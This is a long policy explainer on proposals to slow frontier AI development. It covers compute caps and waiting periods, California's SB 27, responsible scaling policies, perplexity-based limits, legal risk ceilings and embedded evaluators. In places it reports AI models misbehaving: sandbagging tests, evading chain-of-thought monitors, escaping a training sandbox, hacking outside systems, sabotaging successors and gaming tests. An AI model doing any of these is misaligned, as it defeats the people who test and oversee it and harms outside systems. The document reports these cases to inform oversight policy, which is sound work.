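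The figures in the table are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could easily be much shorter or longer. The group assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. If companies could exempt small upgrades, the delay would shrink.

The underlying model also assumes that the world's stock of AI compute grows on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to AI. Its most important assumption concerns research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. According to ronbodkin, the model assumes that AI's research taste will rise by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. He thinks one part of it, judging whether a good test result means that an AI model is really better, will rise far more slowly. Testing for this is hard to automate, and companies may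 learn the answer only when people use the product. When he cut the rate for that part to half a standard deviation, the model's date for the automation of white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is at least four times as large as the effect of the 60- to 90-day wait.

The AI Futures Project's model has done badly against recent events. Lifland and colleagues take METR's November report to mean that AI alone was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance. Their adjusted forecasts all show AI research becoming fully automatable in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They could not reach a firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. It underestimated the acceleration, which should worry people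 more than an overestimate would. But an error this large makes the model a poor guide to whether a rule would gain two months or four.

### IFP's conditional version

Part of IFP's study examines the July letter's three claims one at a time. IFP found empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research. The claims that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is the right response rest more on qualitative arguments, which IFP could not rule out. IFP complains that the signatories gave no specific justification for any of the three claims. METR's later estimate of a twofold speed-up strengthens the case that AI is already accelerating progress, though it covers only one company and has a wide range.

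IFP also says automated research might disappoint because AI has improved fastest on tasks with answers that software can check, such as mathematics, and those gains may not carry over to messy work where nobody can say exactly what a correct answer is. This resembles ronbodkin's argument about research taste. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many who worry little about extinction expect very capable AI within a few years but think it will change the physical world slowly. To them, a pause gives up real benefits for protection they don't need yet, and a waiting period offers protection while giving up less.

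Given this uncertainty, IFP would slow automated AI research only under certain conditions. Officials and experts would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to customer services, new applications, safety research or defences for society. The aim would be to avoid sudden jumps in capabilities every week or day, though capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

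IFP does not say where the thresholds should be. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to develop guidelines, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. It explicitly does not recommend applying them now. This is sensible if the danger is years away, but the guidelines might not be ready in time if Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027.

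The two groups broadly agree about verification. Both think the United States could enforce limits within its borders using present technology and the threat of legal action. An agreement with China would be much harder to verify. The available methods are immature, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of the problem. IFP warns that without better methods, governments might be able to verify only crude measures such as shutting down data centres, in which case "pacing" AI development would in practice mean pausing it.

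Even in the United States, regulators lack basic information about how companies divide their compute between training, experiments and customers, because the law generally does not require companies to disclose it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large a cut the 5 per cent share would be. IFP wants companies to publish the breakdown voluntarily.

### Whether the US government could order any of this

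The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require companies to slow down "today", with almost no preparation. One reader replied that no statute mentions compute shares, training runs or capability limits, so officials would have to interpret an older law broadly. The Defense Production Act is a wartime tool for increasing factory output, so it seems poorly suited to ordering data centres to do less. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks even weaker as a legal basis because the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs.

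Specialists have reached conclusions similar to the reader's, which was not a formal legal opinion. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that robust oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation", though it lists both acts among the powers that might achieve some of the same goals. The legal publication Lawfare considered whether a president could make companies submit models for vetting, which is a milder demand than pacing, and fairly quickly dismissed the emergency powers act as a basis for this.

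The Trump administration has already restricted frontier models without a dedicated law. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. These restrictions governed who could use the models, so they do not establish that the government can tell a company what to do with its own chips and researchers.

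The same reader estimated that a new federal statute and the rules to implement it would take four to six years. Others answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The AI Futures Project also thinks a state government or an agreement among the companies might be enough for some of its proposals.

California legislators introduced a package on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another bill, SB 27, would cap the share of compute spent on frontier research and require a waiting period for new models, both from 1 April 2027. Senator Josh Becker wrote SB 27, and Attorney General Rob Bonta helped introduce a bill for AI "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen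 AI guardrails*. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

SB 27 would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. The wait would start when the developer last changed the model's parameters, so a company could not declare a model finished and keep improving it in the meantime.

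Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, hope the bill could gain a year or so, "quite optimistically". They advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they list many loopholes. Independent checks of the companies' compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Developers could choose the counting method that made their research share look smallest. Start-ups not covered by the law could do research with the newest models, and the results might get back to the big companies.

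Their main concern is that neither the cap nor the wait covers models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms have improved so much that a new model below that threshold can probably outperform the larger, older models a company could use after waiting several months. A company could then obey the law and still do its research with the better model.

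## Limits set by measured capability or demonstrated safety

Compute shares and waiting periods apply whether or not anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Another family of rules depends on what a model can do and how well its developer can protect people from it. The basic form is an if-then commitment:

1. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous without protection, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon.
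2. It chooses tests that would reveal the capability, and decides when to run them.
3. It decides in advance which safeguards a model with that capability needs.
4. If a model has the capability and the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops training it or keeps it off the market until they are.

People who disagree about AI can agree on such a rule. Someone who thinks no model will ever help build a weapon expects the rule's condition never to be met, so they have little reason to object. But the rule depends on accurate tests. A model that does well on a hard test of weapons knowledge probably has that knowledge, but one that fails may only have needed a better prompt or more attempts. A developer could also make its model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the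 tested tasks and by having AI models search the company's research records for signs of it.

### Responsible scaling policies since 2023

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, with rising safety levels modeled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to test its models each time effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

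These promises have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy led it to release Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stricter filters than its earlier models, though it did not lead to a pause. The company had not established that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

The commitments to stop have since weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards. Its revised policy separated the steps it would take alone from those it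 recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic would still delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a condition for stopping, so ControlAI's claim that these policies let companies scale without limits was not literally true of it. But each company wrote and graded its own tests and could rewrite the rules, and the claim looks stronger after the 2025 and 2026 revisions.

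At the Bletchley summit, Amodei answered that the policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He has since defended Anthropic's broader strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. In an example quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too, and that it could set a good example from second place. The weakened promises suggest that the strategy is also limited because a company will more readily copy a practice that attracts recruits than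 one that might lose it the lead.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

If no company will stop alone, all of them could accept the same limits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. Developers would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and would loosen the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

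Most responsible scaling policies focus on particular dangers, such as help with weapons. Altman and Brockman worry more generally that even if developers align a model perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On that view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify lifting the limit.

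Developers today often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This check would fail if the model could plan without writing anything down, or if it wrote only what would pass the monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wants the limits to hold until developers understand their models better and have better tools, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Pachocki also wants companies to agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims.

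OpenAI has not said what number the first limit would be set at, who would check that companies comply or what penalty they would face if they didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concludes in his commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that the proposal is a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair description of the proposal so far, since it does not yet set a limit that a company could break.

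OpenAI already supported slowing down before this proposal, but it also had reasons to keep going. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". The same plan made building an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals, and they expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

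OpenAI cites its own conduct in September as evidence that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. After an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Constantin gives no figure for this disadvantage, but it is plausible, because competitors can use such weeks to catch up. Still, like Anthropic's postponed training run, the pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while without common rules.

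### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limits on capability need a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. As KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains, developers measure it on text that the model did not see in training. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of N tokens, then:

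log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. Their average, about 0.80, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call "loss". The perplexity is about 2.24, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

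OpenAI tested its models on some of its internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 per cent.

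Pachocki chose perplexity because he thinks that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text, and that the many other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company can also measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before the model has learned to act as an agent, so a limit could take effect early.

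Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which compute thresholds miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus making this point. For example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute to train than the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the California and New York laws begin to apply.

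### Anthropic's figures and objections

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. The curve's last three points represent unreleased internal models from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The companies' curves don't show which company is ahead because each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes can be compared.

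Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning. He uses OpenAI's own models to support the first objection. The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

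| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The difference in capability came largely from reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to reason at length. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capabilities, and Kaplan concludes that loss gives only "a lower bound".

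Independent evidence supports him. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. Yet Mowshowitz points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so it would not have reflected most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Perplexity has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so it may be a better guide to the recent acceleration.

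Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could plausibly be 35 to 75 per cent of the uncapped speed. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. A real cap would also give companies a reason to put more effort into everything except pretraining, and this effect cannot be measured from his data on uncapped models.

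The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that OpenAI had measured perplexity on code, while developers have been training recent models to focus more on code. Ivanov's data weaken this criticism, because he got much the same result on web pages, code and miscellaneous text.

A company could, in principle, easily game a limit based on perplexity, because one very bad prediction can greatly change the average. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity on text containing that letter is infinite, however capable the model is. An inspector would notice that trick, but a company might find a subtler way to avoid crossing the limit. Honest companies would also get different scores if they split text into different tokens, so a common limit would need a common test set and a correction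 for those differences.

A low perplexity score does not guarantee correct predictions either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. If each token has only two possibilities, a model that gives the correct token a 51 per cent probability every time will always have the right best guess, and its perplexity is 1.96. Another model gives the correct token a 95 per cent probability nine times out of ten and 40 per cent the tenth time. Its best guess is wrong once in ten, but its perplexity is lower, at 1.15.

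Kaplan's third objection, the most important for safety, is that a company unable to improve pretraining might build a smaller base model and compensate with heavier reinforcement learning. Models already exploit loopholes in their tests, and more reinforcement learning could make this worse. A cap on loss alone might therefore slow capability gains somewhat while making new models harder to trust.

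Pachocki, though, asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", not a cap on loss alone, and Kaplan's alternative would fit that description. Kaplan would use a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside auditors verify the results.

Neither perplexity nor a general capability score shows in advance where a particular danger begins. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Pachocki can identify the score at which mathematical breakthroughs began because they have already happened. He predicts transformation in the 0.68 to 0.70 range but cannot say what form it will take. Regulators would have to set the limit well short of that range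 or rely on separate tests for each danger, as the responsible scaling policies do.

### A legal ceiling on risk

A law could instead limit risk directly. Under the strongest option in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal, the government would set a maximum level of existential risk for each company. The company would argue in a safety case that it was below the limit, and might present evidence that its models cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop them, or that they would not try. Several outside assessors would each estimate the company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company.

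The group's example covers three frontier companies during the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Each company may run an average risk of 1 per cent a month:

3 companies × 18 months = 54 company-months

chance of no catastrophe = 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 58%

chance of a catastrophe ≈ 42%

This assumes the companies' risks are independent. If all three shared the same flaw, the total would be somewhat lower. The group rounds the total to about 40 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if nobody slowed down, which works out at roughly 2.5 per cent per company per month.

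Few people would accept such a limit in any other industry. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour an aircraft flies. A 1 per cent monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project chose 1 per cent because it guessed that the United States could not go lower on its own without falling behind China. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

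Under a monthly ceiling, the total risk allowed grows with the length of the dangerous period. If companies slowed down to comply and the period lasted three years instead of 18 months, a steady risk of 1 per cent a month would add up to about 30 per cent. Slowing down reduces the total only if it lowers the monthly risk by more than enough to offset the extra months. A law meant to limit the total would have to tighten the ceiling as the period grew longer.

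This approach rewards safety, whereas a compute cap rewards only slowness. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer training methods, even ones that are ten times less efficient, because these would lower every company's assessed risk. A company that caught a model trying to give its successor its own goals would have a reason to withdraw that model, not just to train the next one more slowly. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a limit on near-term risk gives them little reason to fund alignment research whose benefits would come years later. Such a limit also leaves out some harm to others, such as the risk that a rival steals or copies a company's model.

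### How well assessors can judge the risk

In August the AI Futures Project thought a risk ceiling was probably the ideal system, though difficult to run. By December it had published a separate argument against basing the pace on safety cases for now. Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. It is easier to count chips than to agree whether a company's risk is 0.5% or 2%. He writes that with "the current state of the science of risk assessment", contested judgement calls about blocking a model seem impossible to avoid.

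METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, is the best recent test of such judgements. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

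METR and Anthropic agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about much of the support for it, and that support would matter a great deal under a legal ceiling. New models will undermine the argument from limited capability first. A company would then have to rely on safeguards and alignment, where METR found the evidence weak. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model. He expects many problems with that power, but he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest.

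## Government testing, outside inspectors and the power to block a model

Enforcing a limit on capability or risk requires someone to measure a model's capability or risk and someone who can stop a company that exceeds the limit. In the United States, AI companies mostly choose their own inspectors, and Congress has not passed a law designed to let officials block a dangerous model. The 2026 proposals differ mainly in how early inspectors get access and what happens when they find a problem.

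### From voluntary audit to licence

Oversight can range from an invitation to a veto:

1. In a voluntary audit, the company picks the outsiders, sets their terms and can end the arrangement.
2. A disclosure law, such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, makes the company publish its safety plans and report incidents. Outsiders can then hold it to its word, but the company still writes the documents.
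3. Testing by a government agency gives officials results of their own. They can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.
4. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and can examine training runs, monitoring and staff practices as well as the finished model.
5. A release licence keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it, so unresolved doubts delay the release.
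6. A licence for training or internal use applies earlier still, before the company trains the model or uses it itself.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm while only the company is using it, for instance by sabotaging its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a release licence would have come too late to prevent the attack.

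### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, as should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

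Unlike many rules, the accord covers training. But only one of its layers comes from outside the company, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can do little if executives ignore it and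 the board committee does not overrule them.

### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

Amodei had already promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

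Embedding a team is a real change from earlier reviews because the team can look for problems that nobody at the company has mentioned. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, depended on what the company chose to supply, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

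Sam Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is much narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months. The team is studying whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. Team members can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish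 it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought and many records of past training runs, and can use at least one internal-only model. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. The staff take no payment, but OpenAI approves them, can request redactions, and bars them from publishing results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to a board committee.

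METR's assignment looks broader, judging by the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The group will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it breaks Altman's promise. He also thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which suggests that a company can comply while giving outsiders fairly little access.

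Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

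The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the worst restriction, because a model may be most dangerous before its release. The evaluators' right to describe their limits at least lets readers know which questions remain open.

Evaluators with wider access would still lack a regulator's authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR nevertheless called Anthropic's risk report inadequate in October. But Gyges is right about authority, which undermines Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority. Evaluators with deep access are also targets for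 theft. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

### The federal proposals

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", under which companies can voluntarily submit models for clearance before release. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", that would make a pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compulsory.

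Under the blueprint, CAISI could not block a release, as Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading written for the Institute for Security and Technology. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Private auditors would check large developers every year, but against the developers' own safety frameworks. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

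Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026) and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

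Anthropic's plan, also from June, is modelled on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. Amodei's November outline explicitly extends the blocking power to training and internal use. In the passages that Lifland quotes, a company would have to assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would be compulsory.

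| Proposal | Trigger | Inspector | Power to stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Company volunteers a model before release | Federal government | None over companies that stay out | None for staying out |
| White House accord | Training or deploying a frontier model | Internal team, outside evaluator and board committee | Left to the company | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release of a frontier model, plus a yearly audit | CAISI and private auditors | None, and release can go ahead after a deadline | Liability for severe harm, on undefined terms |
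| Great American AI Act draft | Audits of frontier developers twice a year | Auditors | None reported | None reported |
| Amodei's outline | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Government can block all three | Not specified, but existing liability for careless harm continues |

None of the three legislative plans is law. OpenAI's and Amodei's are proposals rather than bills. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft to gather comments before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). In July, a bipartisan group turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

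Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Lotz expects the coming shift in power in Washington to matter as calls for restrictions on AI grow.

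### The fight over preemption

The bills are also part of a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version that would have exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, if those laws did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

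Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. In 2026 the White House proposed a framework that, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, would preempt state laws without creating a new regulator. The Great American AI Act draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years.

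Developers want one set of definitions and deadlines. California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt what the states have already worked out and then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. It argues that these risks are national, and often international.

Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft within days. A three-year freeze would probably suspend California's and New York's frontier laws and prevent California from passing stricter ones, such as the proposed cap on research compute. Khan warns of a gap if Congress suspends the state laws before CAISI has developed the tests meant to replace them. Congress could copy SB 53's disclosure rules immediately, but there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Delaying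 preemption until the federal tests were running would prevent that gap.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, with states free to go further. He differs from OpenAI on this question of preemption. In the same passage, quoted by Mowshowitz, he rejects any weakening of companies' liability for harm. OpenAI's blueprint would not give companies blanket protection from liability either.

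These plans would treat deepfake laws differently. Trump's December 2025 order told his advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. The White House framework would also let states enforce general laws that protect children, including bans on AI-made child sexual abuse material, but it would stop them from penalising a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. A state could therefore still prosecute a person who shared a fake nude of a child, but might not be able to sue the company whose model made it.

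OpenAI's version of preemption, limited to frontier risks, would probably leave most deepfake laws in place. The draft act's effect is harder to predict, because a law requiring developers to block certain images could count as a law on AI development. Mowshowitz, by contrast, sees room for preemption on deepfakes, labelling and child safety, where the questions are more ordinary, but not on frontier models.

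### Could officials use a blocking power well?

The objection about staff depends partly on how many evaluators would be needed. Apollo's pilot takes 24 person-months and, by Apollo's own account, covers only part of one model's training. If five companies each trained four frontier models a year, twenty assessments of that size would take 480 person-months, or 40 people working full time for a year. Experienced evaluators are harder to find than money. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly the yearly budget that IFP wants for CAISI. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier companies to examine, the government might work faster and more independently by doing the assessments itself than by waiting for a private auditing industry to develop.

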